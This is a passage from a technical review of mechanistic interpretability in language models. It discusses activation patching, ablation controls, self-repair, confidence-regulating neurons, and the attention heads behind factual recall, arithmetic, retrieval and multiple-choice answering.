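The last three components look the same when only the donor in the first row is used. The donor in the second row has the same answer as the recipient, "Mary", so carrying over that token changes nothing. But the first name is "Mary" in this donor and "John" in the recipient, so if the output changes to "John", the component must carry something that later layers still use to choose the name. The donor with Anna separates a component that copies out the answer from one that carries the repeated name, since "not John" still leads to "Mary" in the recipient.

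In Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the choice of donor prompt affected how many Name Movers patching detected. When the prompts differed in which name was repeated, patching single heads detected only one of the three. When the prompts had different names in the same positions, almost every variant of the method detected all three. Zhang and Nanda suggest that the first contrast traces the answer's identity or position, while the second traces where the model processes the names.

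They also patched the S-Inhibition heads, the earlier heads that turn the Name Movers' attention away from the repeated name. On a scale where 0 is the recipient's logit difference and 1 is the donor's, this gave 1.04, a full recovery of the answer. When they disrupted the recipient with random noise instead of using another sentence, the same patch gave only 0.49. The noise had also disturbed the Name Movers' attention, so they could no longer properly use the restored signal. A patch may therefore fail because the recipient run is damaged, even when the patched component is important.

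A component that carries an intermediate variable may only be relaying it from an earlier component that computed it. To find where the variable first appears, researchers have to repeat the test on earlier components and check what information reached them. The case that a component does part of the computation is much stronger if its inputs contain the separate names but not the position of the answer, and its output contains that position.

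### Comparing with an offset or a random vector

When an intervention improves accuracy, a researcher can test how much of the gain a constant would give. The researcher leaves the model unchanged, adds a single number, chosen on labelled examples, to the yes-minus-no margin, and measures accuracy on new examples. With $K$ answers, there are $K-1$ numbers to choose. The comparison is fair only if the intervention's strength was chosen on the same labelled examples.

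If the offset does as well as the intervention, the gain is not evidence of computation on the input. Dong and colleagues found this in most of their comparisons with steering. But the intervention may still depend on the input. Two methods that each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly could disagree on up to 40% of them if their errors don't overlap. Comparing their answers question by question, or checking whether the intervention shifts every margin by a similar amount, is a stronger test than comparing accuracies.

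Even if an intervention beats a single offset, it may only be adding a different constant for each prompt format, for instance 2 when the question comes first and 4 when it comes last. Fitting a separate offset for each format would test this.

Adding any large vector disturbs a model, and the disturbance alone might move it toward some default answer. Random vectors with the same norm (length) as the steering vector control for this. If they produce the same change when added at the same layer and position, the steering vector's direction is probably irrelevant.

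A steering vector that has a larger effect than random vectors may still only push the output toward "yes". In a residual stream with 4,096 entries, a random vector typically has only about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1/64, of its length along any given direction. A vector that points directly from "no" to "yes" will push toward "yes" about 64 times as hard as a typical random vector of the same length. A better test for output bias is to compare the steering vector with one that is built to point from "no" to "yes" and shifts the margins on control questions by the same amount.

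For sets of components, the equivalent control is to remove a random set that does similar damage. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads in GPT-2 small that take over when the three Name Movers are removed. They ranked heads by how much more they matter after the removal, which placed known backup heads above other heads with an AUC of 0.94. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the Name Movers in depth, damage to the task and displacement of the output. When they removed those sets instead, the AUC was only 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed and not just on how much the removal disturbs the model.

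### Why attributions and ablations disagree

Removing a component often changes a logit by more or less than its direct logit attribution, for three main reasons.

Normalisation is the simplest. Because the final scale depends on all the components together, removing one rescales the contributions of the others. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, write the change in a logit $z$ after replacing the output of a head in the last layer as

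$$\Delta z = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big) z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d,$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the scales before and after, and $\Delta d$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. Suppose the logit is 10 and the head contributed 0.5. If the scale shrinks so that $S/S' = 1.02$, the logit falls by only 0.31. At a ratio of 1.06 it rises by 0.07, and the model appears to do better without a head that was helping it.

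Self-repair in the broader sense also includes changes in later heads and MLP layers that make up for what a researcher removed. Rushing and Nanda measure it as the actual change in the logit minus the change in the component's direct contribution. If a head contributed 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text, though its size varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model overcompensated.

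When Gong and colleagues removed GPT-2 small's three Name Movers, the average logit difference fell by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating the Name Movers alone would therefore make them look nearly unnecessary. When the researchers removed the backups too, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects.

It is still unclear how much of this comes from normalisation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation compensates for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but they call the figure a rough guide. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. The two figures don't contradict each other, because Ahmad and colleagues replaced a neuron's signal with the opposite one instead of removing it, which doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream.

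Ahmad and colleagues also dispute the usual view that backup components switch on when an earlier signal is weakened. On judgements of true and false statements, most of the later components they tested responded in proportion to the signal from one or two earlier neurons. Of the 81 components that this signal could reach, 52 pushed against it and 16 pushed with it. A component that pushes against the signal pushes less when the signal is weakened, which looks like a backup switching on. One such neuron in a Gemma model contributed −2.1 to the correct verdict in the normal run and +3.9 once they had reversed the signal strongly enough.

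The finding covers a single task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the components because their weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold elsewhere. But the mechanism explains how attribution and ablation can disagree when both are correct. In Rushing and Nanda's illustration, an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one subtracts $0.7x$ in response. Attribution assigns $x$ to the early component, but removing it lowers the logit by only $0.3x$.

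The third reason is erasure, in which a later component removes what an earlier one wrote to the residual stream. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found that six heads in the third layer of a four-layer transformer mostly cancelled the output of a head in the first layer. According to direct logit attribution, the first-layer head promoted "bottom" over "top" on the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". The attribution hardly changed when they replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated pieces of text.

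By the definitions used here, that head has an output bias toward "bottom". But the later heads remove most of it before it can affect the answer, so the model as a whole may not have this bias. Janiak and colleagues recommend using prompts with different right answers, so that spurious attributions cancel, and also using activation patching to measure effects that pass through later components.

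A component's role may also depend on which others are active. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) learned a multiplier between 0 and 1 for the output of every attention head in several Llama models, and repeated the fitting ten times from different random starting points. Across their tasks, 84% of heads clearly helped or hindered in at least one fit. On grammar tasks, fewer than 2% helped in all ten. If many different sets of heads are each enough for a task, there may be no single figure for how much one head contributes.

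### A warning from "bias heads"

Several methods aim to find attention heads responsible for social bias, which here means stereotyped answers about groups of people, not output bias. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) examines one of these methods on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The method has a model choose which of two groups better fits a trait. It labels the response unfair if the model picks a group and fair if the model declines. It then scores every head on each kind of response and removes the heads that score highly only on unfair ones.

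On 61 questions put to the Qwen model, removing a role-play persona from the prompt lowered the share of unfair responses by 0.787, from 0.967 to 0.180. Masking the identified heads changed the share by 0.000, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.063. On a separate set of 80 questions, masking raised it by 0.013 or 0.111, depending on how Alam read an ambiguous step in the original method. Masking one selection of heads in the Llama model seemed to lower the share by 0.127, but Alam excluded that result because 31% of the responses had become too damaged to classify.

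Alam also masked heads that scored highly only on the fair responses. Across the two models, 21 answers changed from declining to choosing a group and none changed the other way, so the experiment could detect effects. In the Qwen model, masking random sets of heads from the same layers gave unfair shares from 0.641 to 1.000, compared with 0.762 for the unmodified model, so a researcher who tried only one random set could have reached almost any conclusion about whether the chosen heads were special.

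Controls can agree and still be wrong, as happened when Alam tested what the head scores measured. In the Qwen model, the scores had a correlation of −0.950 with scores based only on response length, and four further checks supported the same explanation. Alam then used new prompts that asked for long or short answers. Length explained only 1% of the variation in the scores among the short answers, while which prompt the model received explained 64% across all the prompts.

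Within the short-answer prompt, the responses labelled unfair were nearly the same ones that contained a group's name, partly because the labelling rule looks for such names. So these data can't show whether a head encodes a stereotype or just promotes the names of groups. Alam used compressed versions of both models and fewer questions than the original method (60 instead of 2,516 to identify the heads), and doesn't rule out that social bias can be located in attention heads. To separate the two explanations, Alam suggests holding the prompt constant or comparing the model's probabilities for a fixed set of candidate answers.

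## Which parts of a language model push toward answers, and when is that part of the computation?

Researchers have found several kinds of neurons and attention heads that raise the scores of possible answers. Some promote mostly the same tokens regardless of the question, while others promote only tokens that fit the question. A component that promotes many wrong answers as well as the right one may still be part of the computation, because a model can reach an answer by adding up the effects of several such components.

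### Confidence and word frequency

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes two kinds of neuron in the last MLP layer that change how confident a model is. One kind, entropy neurons, is named after the measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over tokens. Their output vectors are large but point in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. GPT-2 small has roughly a dozen such directions among the 768 dimensions of its residual stream. Entropy neurons therefore add almost nothing to any logit directly. Instead, they make the final residual stream vector larger, so the normalisation before the unembedding divides by a larger number and shrinks all the logit differences by the same factor.

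Suppose the logits are 5 for "Mary" and 2 for "John", and an entropy neuron doubles the divisor. The difference falls from 3 to 1.5. Between the two names, the probability of "Mary" falls from 95% to 82%, but "Mary" is still more likely.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this mechanism by replacing each neuron's activation with its average, once letting the normalisation scale adjust and once holding it fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, the effect on the model's prediction error was about the same both times. For six entropy neurons, the effect was much smaller with the scale fixed. Direct logit attribution also holds the scale fixed, so it misses most of what these neurons do.

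An entropy neuron rarely changes which token ranks first, so it can't create the appearance of success on an accuracy test, but it can distort the logit difference. If a neuron halves every logit difference, removing it doubles the average correct-minus-wrong difference on a balanced test without changing any answers. The average logit difference therefore works well for controlling for constant pushes toward an answer, but it doesn't control for changes of scale.

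Entropy neurons respond strongly to the input even though they promote no particular token. When Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 100 tokens of ordinary text followed by the same 100 tokens again, the model became very confident during the repetition. Capping one entropy neuron at its average activation from the first copy reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. The neuron had been lowering the model's confidence, which increases the loss slightly when a prediction is right and reduces it a lot when the model is confidently wrong.

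Token frequency neurons favour particular tokens. If $f_y$ is token $y$'s share of the training text, such a neuron adds roughly $k \log f_y$ to the logit of $y$, apart from a constant shared by all tokens, where $k$ depends on the neuron's activation. On a yes-or-no question, the neuron therefore adds roughly $k \log(f_{\text{yes}}/f_{\text{no}})$ to the yes-minus-no margin. If "yes" is three times as common as "no" and $k$ is 0.5, the neuron adds 0.55 to the margin, whichever answer is right.

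These neurons resemble a plain output bias more than any other component in this section does. The size of their push still varies from prompt to prompt, but it is linked to the model's confidence, not to which answer is correct. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, predictions were closer to overall word frequencies when the model was less certain. Falling back on word frequencies is a sensible default for predicting text, but it doesn't help the model choose between two answers.

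One neuron in that model moves the predictions toward the overall word frequencies by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. It has this effect because the model, on average, predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency justifies. We therefore can't infer a neuron's effect on the final output from the tokens it promotes alone, because that effect also depends on the biases of the other components.

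### Heads that rest on the first token

An attention head's weights on earlier positions must add up to 1, even when none of those positions is relevant. Many heads then put most of their weight on the first token. That token can't receive information from later text, so its content is identical on every prompt that begins with it. A head that attends almost entirely to the first token writes nearly the same vector on all those prompts. If this vector points toward "yes", the head has an output bias toward "yes".

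The bias can also vary with the prompt. Suppose the vector would add 1 to the yes-minus-no margin if the head put all its attention on the first token. It adds 0.95 on a prompt where the first token gets a weight of 0.95, but only 0.2 on a prompt where other tokens draw the head's attention and that weight drops to 0.2. The contribution can change this way even if nothing the head read is relevant to whether the answer is "yes". To show that a component helps with the task, it is therefore not enough to show that its contribution varies with the prompt, because the contribution has to vary with the right answer.

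Setting such a head's output to zero removes the resting vector along with everything else. Stolfo and colleagues instead forced all of a head's attention onto the first token, which keeps the resting vector and removes whatever the head would have read from other tokens. They did this to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. Ablating one induction head this way substantially lowered the activation of the entropy neuron described above. Ablating three together brought the neuron close to its level before the text began to repeat.

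### Recalling a fact by adding two broad pushes

Factual recall is the strongest case for treating broad answer promotion as a real part of a mechanism. *Summing Up the Facts* studies prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The method relies on the fact that a head's output is itself a sum over the positions it attends to. If the head gives position $j$ a weight of $\alpha_j$, and would write the vector $\mathbf{r}_j$ from there at full weight, then its direct logit attribution to answer $y$ is

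$$\sum_j \alpha_j\, \mathbf{r}_j \cdot \mathbf{u}_y .$$

We can work out how much of the push toward an answer comes from the subject ("The Colosseum") and how much comes from the relation ("is in the country of").

Subject heads get at least ten times as much of their push from the subject as from the relation. They promote facts about the subject whether or not they answer the question. For example, on "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head promotes "basketball". Relation heads get their push from the relation words and promote many countries, in almost the same proportions whatever the subject. The MLP layers also promote many countries at the final position, without favouring the right one.

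The invented numbers below show how these pushes can combine.

| Contribution from | "Italy" | "Rome" | "Spain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Relation heads and MLP layers | 3 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Sum | 6 | 4 | 3.5 |

The subject heads alone would give "Rome", and the relation heads and MLP layers alone would give "Spain". Their sum gives "Italy", with a lead of 2.

Whether a contribution counts as output bias depends on which prompts one averages over. On a test that asks only for countries, the middle row never changes, so by the definition used here it is entirely output bias. Replacing it with its average over the test would have no effect, but setting it to zero would make the model answer "Rome". If the prompt is changed to "The Colosseum is in the city of", the same components should promote cities instead, so on a test that mixes the two kinds of question their contribution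 depends on the input.

This suggests testing any component that promotes a whole class of answers, including heads that recognise a task's label set, by changing the kind of answer the question asks for. A relation head would stop promoting countries when the question asks for a city. A fixed steering vector that promotes countries could do as well as the relation heads on the country questions, but it would still promote countries on the city questions.

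The logit difference between two candidate answers is a poor tool for finding these components because it is designed to cancel their effects. *Summing Up the Facts* makes this criticism of the work on indirect objects. Subtracting the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary" isolates how the model chooses between the names, but omits how it determines that a name should come next.

A component that pushes toward the same answer on every input can still be essential to the task. *Summing Up the Facts* gives a toy example in which a model decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One component adds 1 to "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 to "true" if it is divisible by 3, and a constant adds 1.5 to "false", so "true" wins only when both conditions hold.

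| Number | "True" | "False" | Output | Output without the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1.5 | "true" | "true" |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | "false" | "true" |
| 9 | 1 | 1.5 | "false" | "true" |

The constant is the same for every number, but it changes the test from "divisible by 2 or 3" to "divisible by both". In a trained model, a bias like this would be part of the algorithm, even though the other two components detect divisibility.

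The roles of heads in real models are less clearly separated than in the Colosseum example. Some heads draw on both the subject and the relation. Even the information these heads take from the relation words often favours the right answer, because earlier layers have already moved information about the subject to those words. Preliminary results in *Summing Up the Facts* also suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. The dataset was small and handwritten, and a prompt qualified if the right answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens. So there is better evidence that broad pushes add up to the answer than that separate heads supply them.

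### Name Movers and the heads that oppose them

The Name Mover heads in GPT-2 small promote a name that depends on the sentence. Wang and colleagues found that these heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59, and that the more weight a head gave to a name, the more it raised that name's logit. To check that the heads copy names in general, the researchers took the model's representation of a name after the first MLP layer and calculated what each head would write if it attended only to that name. For the Name Mover heads, the name was among the five most promoted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

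That calculation doesn't use a question, which supports treating Name Movers as answer writers. They are part of the computation in the sense that something has to carry the answer to the output, but studying them alone would not explain why the model chose "Mary". The heads that write the answer letter in multiple-choice questions may play a similar role.

Wang and colleagues also found two Negative Name Mover heads, which attend to names in the same way but lower their logits. These heads tend to lower the logit of whichever name is correct, not of "Mary" in particular. Wang and colleagues speculate that they are a hedge against confident mistakes. If so, they serve a similar purpose to entropy neurons, but they lower one name's logit rather than shrinking the differences between all logits.

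Suppression can also work in favour of the true answer. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". In 96% of 10,000 cases, the model ranked the false completion from the prompt ("Google") above the true one ("Apple"). The most active heads all attended to the false completion, whichever answer they supported, and the heads that supported "Apple" did so mainly by lowering the logit of "Google". Measuring only the logit of "Apple" would therefore miss most of this effect, and attention patterns alone would not distinguish the two groups of heads.

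### Arithmetic with overlapping patterns

Arithmetic combines features of the previous two cases, because each component promotes many answers, as a relation head does, but which answers it promotes depends on the specific problem. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) examines how several language models, mainly Llama-3-8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where neurons in the middle and late MLP layers promote the result. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to preserve most of the model's performance on each of the four basic operations.

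Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one recognisable pattern. One neuron in layer 24 is highly active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and its output vector promotes the numbers in that range. Others respond to properties of the result, such as its digits or its remainder after division. Some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers in the problem, and these often pass information to later layers instead of promoting a result.

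Here is how three invented neurons, each adding 1 to every result that fits its pattern, could single out 158.

| Results the neuron promotes | 158 | 168 | 128 | 161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ending in 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leaving a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

No single neuron identifies the answer, but only 158 fits all three patterns. On a test where every answer lies between 150 and 180, the first neuron would add the same amount to the same numbers on every question, so it would look like an output bias. A test with a wider range of answers would show that the neuron responds to the problem.

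It is harder to tell whether these neurons compute the result or only write it to the residual stream. Nikankin and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read the answer from the model's activations, and these succeeded only at the final position and from layer 16 onward. The circuit has no attention heads in those layers. This is good evidence that the MLP layers as a group receive the separate numbers and compute the result, but weaker evidence about individual neurons. By layer 24 the answer is already present in the residual stream, so the neuron for 150 to 180 could be reading a finished result and promoting numbers near it.

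The circuit's reported faithfulness of 0.96 is based on the logit of the right answer divided by the largest logit. A circuit can score well on this measure while ranking a wrong number slightly higher, so the figure doesn't mean that the circuit alone answers 96% of problems correctly.

If the neurons perform arithmetic, they should also be active when the same problem appears in another form. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared problems written as symbols, word problems and Python code in three Llama models. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and found the most overlap among the top 50 to 100 in each layer. When they kept only the shared neurons in the later layers, about 100 to 500 per layer were enough to preserve nearly all of the performance on addition and subtraction. Removing the shared neurons quickly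 destroyed that performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. They left the earlier layers and all the attention heads intact throughout.

Naganna and colleagues then took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one.

| Operation | Failures corrected |
|---|---|
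| Addition and subtraction | Over 97% |
| Multiplication | 80–85% |
| Division, from word problems to symbols | About 90% |
| Division, from code to symbols | Variable, and lower when they copied more neurons |

Copying random neurons corrected almost nothing. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits. That seems right, but this kind of patching would also succeed if the shared neurons only wrote the answer. The original mistake could be anywhere upstream, such as in heads that delivered the wrong number.

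The data also only partly support the claim that the shared neurons follow the same patterns in every format. A neuron can match several kinds of pattern, and on average only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B matched exactly the same kinds in all three formats (symbols, words and code). The figure was 53.9% for addition and 20.1% for multiplication. Partial agreement was much higher, with any two formats sharing about three quarters of the kinds found in either one. The neurons' roles therefore seem to shift somewhat between formats.

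### Separating retrieval from general promotion

The answer-promoting components that depend most on the input are attention heads that find one relevant passage in a long text and promote the answer it implies. Earlier methods looked for heads that attend to the passage and copy a word from it. These methods fail when the model has to infer the answer, because a head may promote a different word from the one it attends to. For example, it may attend to "Eiffel Tower" and promote "Yuki", the name of a character.

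Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, instead measure what a head writes toward the right answer from each position. With $\phi_j = \alpha_j\, \mathbf{r}_j \cdot \mathbf{u}_y$ for the contribution from position $j$, as in factual recall, and a passage $P$ of $n$ tokens in a text of $N$ tokens, the score at one step is

$$\sum_{j \in P} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j \notin P} \phi_j .$$

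The fraction scales down the contribution from the rest of the text to match the passage's length. Gema and colleagues average the score over all steps at which the model produces a correct answer token.

Suppose the passage has 12 tokens and the text has 3,000. A head that adds 0.02 to the right answer's logit from every position has a direct logit attribution of 60, but the passage contributes 0.24 and the scaled remainder is also 0.24, so its score, the difference between the two, is zero. A head that attends to the first token and adds 3 from there scores about −0.01. In an illustration by Gema and colleagues, a retrieval head adds 4.7 from the passage and 58.3 from everywhere else. The scaled remainder is 0.23, so the head scores about 4.5, which is high. A high score therefore means that the head adds more per token from the passage than from the rest of the text, though most of its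 total contribution may still come from outside the passage.

The formula includes only the right answer's logit, so a head that promotes every character's name when it attends to the passage also gets a high score. Subtracting the average logit of the other names would correct for this.

The main evidence for the method comes from ablation on NoLiMa, a benchmark in which the question and the relevant passage share few words. Gema and colleagues measured how much the model's output overlapped with the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the model Qwen3-8B they report these results:

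| Heads ablated | Overlap with the reference answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Top 5 by Logit-Contribution Scoring | 0.321 |
| Top 50 by Logit-Contribution Scoring | 0.000 |
| Top 50 by the same contrast, using attention weights only | 0.148 |
| Top 50 by the best earlier copying-based method | 0.292 |
| Random heads, up to 50 | 0.358–0.402 |

Removing the top 50 heads brought the overlap close to zero in five of the six models tested and to about 0.1 in the sixth. However, what a head writes isn't always a better guide to which heads to remove than where it attends. In Gemma-3-27B, removing the top 20 heads ranked by attention alone left an overlap of 0.118, while removing the top 20 ranked by the full score left 0.369.

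In this ablation, Gema and colleagues took the part of the head that determines where it attends and replaced it with its average, so the head attended almost evenly to the whole text. A head that promotes the answer equally from every position would still do so after this change. The damage therefore reflects the loss of targeted attention, not just the loss of a general push toward the answer.

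One could object that the method picks heads that promote the right answer, so removing them is bound to lower that answer's logit. To address this, Gema and colleagues removed the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as promoting the right answer mainly from outside the passage, and performance stayed near its original level. This control isn't entirely convincing, because a head can also score negative by lowering the right answer's logit from within the passage, as a Negative Name Mover might, and removing such a head shouldn't hurt performance.

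The tests on other tasks are more persuasive. Removing the top-scoring heads left arithmetic and the recall of well-known facts close to their original levels, so the models don't need these heads to produce answers in general. On two other long-text benchmarks, removing 50 heads from Qwen3-8B reduced accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 and from 0.62 to 0.20. But across all six models and both benchmarks, removing these heads did the most damage in only 6 of 12 comparisons. The arithmetic and recall questions were also short, so the heads may still support the handling of long texts more generally.

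### The same heads on a different task

A head that retrieves one fact may retrieve another when the task changes. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models a list of facts about which points in a small network are connected, followed by an instruction to report on one of the connections. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they switched the model to a different connection by adding a vector to the activations in an early layer, without changing the written instruction. The same later heads then responded to a different fact.

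The heads' effects on one another also changed. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Falcon model, changing the instruction from checking a two-step path to checking a direct connection more than doubled one head's influence on a later head and reduced its influence on the residual stream further on. Mohapatra and Bassett also predicted how a later head would respond to a change in an earlier one. Using measurements from the current task setting instead of an average over two settings reduced the prediction error by 53.6% in Gemma, but by only 5.0% in Qwen. Labels such as "relation head" and "answer writer" therefore describe what a component does on a given task, and researchers have to test them again on a new one.

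## In multiple-choice questions, do the heads that write the answer letter choose it?

In the few models that researchers have studied closely, the heads that write the answer letter mostly don't choose it. To answer a question with lettered options, a model has to work out which option is right, find its letter (known as symbol binding), and raise that letter's logit above the others. The attention heads that do most to raise the right letter's logit seem to write the letter and do part of the binding, while other heads choose the option.

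### Knowing the answer and naming its letter

A model may correctly answer that corn is yellow but fail to identify "yellow" as option C. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues measured this gap in three sizes of the Chinchilla model in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*. They scored each model on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions, first by the letter it ranked highest and then by the option text it ranked highest.

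| Parameters | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model beat guessing only when the score depended on the text. The two smaller models also performed at chance on an easier test, which asked them to pick the option that matched a given word. Their average loss was about what a model would get by giving each of the four letters a probability of 25%, so they had learned to answer with a letter from A to D but not to pick the correct one.

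If "A" is the right answer too often, a fixed preference for "A" can look like success at any of the three steps. Suppose "A" is right on 70% of questions. A model that always answers "A" scores 70% on exam questions, which looks like knowledge, and 70% on the word-matching test, which looks like symbol binding. A neuron that always raises the logit of "A" has a positive average effect on the right letter, which looks like writing the answer. A model that has learned 40% of the answers and outputs "A" for the rest would score 82% here, compared with 55% on a balanced test.

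Uneven answer keys are a particular risk when language models write the questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models favour certain positions for the right answer even when the options have no letters. A small classifier could predict the right answer's position better than chance from the model's activations on the question text, which comes before the options.

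### The letter heads in Chinchilla

To find the components that write the letter, Lieberum and colleagues used 128 questions from six MMLU topics on which the 70-billion-parameter model did well. They ranked every head and MLP layer by its direct effect on the right letter, relative to its average effect on all four letters. The top 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers, accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Copying the outputs of all 45 from one question into another usually made the model answer the second question with the first question's letter, which couldn't happen if each component favored the same letters by the same amount on every question.

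The heads fell roughly into four groups, depending on where they attend from the final position:

| Group | Where the heads attend |
|---|---|
| Correct letter heads | The letter of the right option |
| Single letter heads | Mostly one fixed letter, whichever option is right |
| Uniform heads | All four letters about equally |
| Amplification heads | The last few tokens of the prompt |

Single letter heads look like a source of output bias, but a constant push toward one letter probably doesn't explain why they rank so high. On this measure, such pushes largely cancel out across questions when each letter is right about equally often, which should be roughly true of a random sample. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that several of these heads might together do something that depends on the question, though no single one seems to.

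Many of the MLP layers also contribute strongly when one or two particular letters are right, and contribute little or do harm when other letters are right. A constant push toward those one or two letters would produce the same pattern. One could test for this by checking whether a layer still raises "A" by the same amount when "A" is wrong.

A more informative weakness of the correct letter heads comes from the layout of the prompt. Each letter comes before the text of its option, and information in these models flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so the activations at the letter "B" can't contain anything about what option B says. A letter head therefore can't identify the right answer from a sign of correctness at that answer's letter, except perhaps by elimination, since the activations at "D" can reflect the first three options. Information about which option is correct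 has to reach the head some other way.

Much of it comes through heads that Lieberum and colleagues call content gatherers. The most important one, in layer 24, has little direct effect on the letters, but patching it changes the answer a great deal. It attends to the last few tokens of the right option's text and copies information from there to the final position, where that information steers the attention of the correct letter heads. Sometimes it splits its attention between two options, which looks like uncertainty about the answer. MLP layers in roughly the first half of the network strengthen each letter's identity at the letter's own position, in the same way whichever option is right.

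This is good evidence that the correct letter heads write a choice that other components have already made, but weaker evidence that the content gatherers make that choice, because something must direct their attention to the right option. Lieberum and colleagues leave open what that is. They also found, but couldn't explain, that nearly all of the 45 components had a negative effect under patching when the correct answer was "B".

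### Do the letter heads look for the "Nth item"?

An attention head decides how much weight to give a position by taking the dot product of two vectors, a query from the current position and a key from the position it might attend to. Lieberum and colleagues split both into an average over many questions and a remainder that varies:

$$q\cdot k = \bar q\cdot\bar k + q_\delta\cdot\bar k + \bar q\cdot k_\delta + q_\delta\cdot k_\delta .$$

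This resembles the split between output bias and input-dependent contribution, but for attention instead of logits. Only the last term contained much information about which letter was right. The varying parts could be compressed from 128 dimensions to three with no loss of performance. In the strongest letter head, the keys for the four letters formed the corners of a tetrahedron in those three dimensions, and the queries pointed toward the corner for the right answer.

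One explanation is that the query encodes something like "third item in the list" and each key encodes its item's position. The head would then attend to the third letter and copy it, whatever it is. If so, the same three dimensions should also work with other labels.

They worked about as well when the researchers changed the punctuation between options or removed the prompt's opening sentence. But with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, they recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The keys and queries still pointed in roughly the same directions, but they were shorter, so the attention was less focused. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly even without intervention, and the letter heads hardly contributed.

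The heads therefore seem to respond partly to an item's place in the list and partly to the specific letters A to D. They are unlikely to rely on a simple count of tokens from the start of the prompt, because patching worked between prompts of different lengths. The dependence on familiar letters makes the heads less general, but it is not an output bias, because the letter they promote still changes with the question.

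### From a position in the list to a letter

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) looked for the same steps in smaller, openly available models. In one of their tests, Colors, the prompt gives a fact such as "Corn is yellow", followed by a question about the colour of corn with four lettered options. Without the options, all the models gave the right colour every time, so failures on the lettered version come from the format. They also placed the right answer in each of the four positions, so a model that always answers "A" scores 25%.

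In one experiment, researchers took two versions of a question, one with the right option at A and the other with it at B. They copied the residual stream at the final position from the B version into the A version, one layer at a time. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, the answer switched to "B" when they copied layer 24. A single attention head in that layer was responsible for most of the effect. The letters' logits rose mainly later, at layers 26 and 29.

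The MLP layers raised all four letters by similar amounts, while attention heads in layers 26, 27 and 29 raised the right letter above the others. A score based on the right letter alone would make both appear to help find the answer.

Unusual labels separate the choice from the letter more clearly. When the options had labels such as Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's intermediate layers first promoted the letters A to D, which weren't in the prompt. The model switched to the prompt's letters only at layer 29. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters made a similar switch at layer 23. These models seem to have a bias toward the usual labels that later layers must override.

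Patching Olmo between prompts labelled A to D and prompts labelled 1 to 4, with the correct option in the same position, also had its main effect at layer 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 represents the position of the answer and layer 29 the symbol at that position. This fits the "Nth item" account of Chinchilla quite well. The experiments covered only questions that the models answered correctly, so they can't show whether wrong answers come from choosing the wrong option or from binding the chosen option to the wrong symbol.

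More recent work supports the same order of events. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes "decision heads" that attend mainly to the text of the options, not their letters. When such a head attends to an option, it copies a representation of that option's identity into the residual stream. The paper places these heads closer to Chinchilla's content gatherers than to its correct letter heads. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) also treats multiple-choice answering as a two-stage computation.

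### Putting the options before the question

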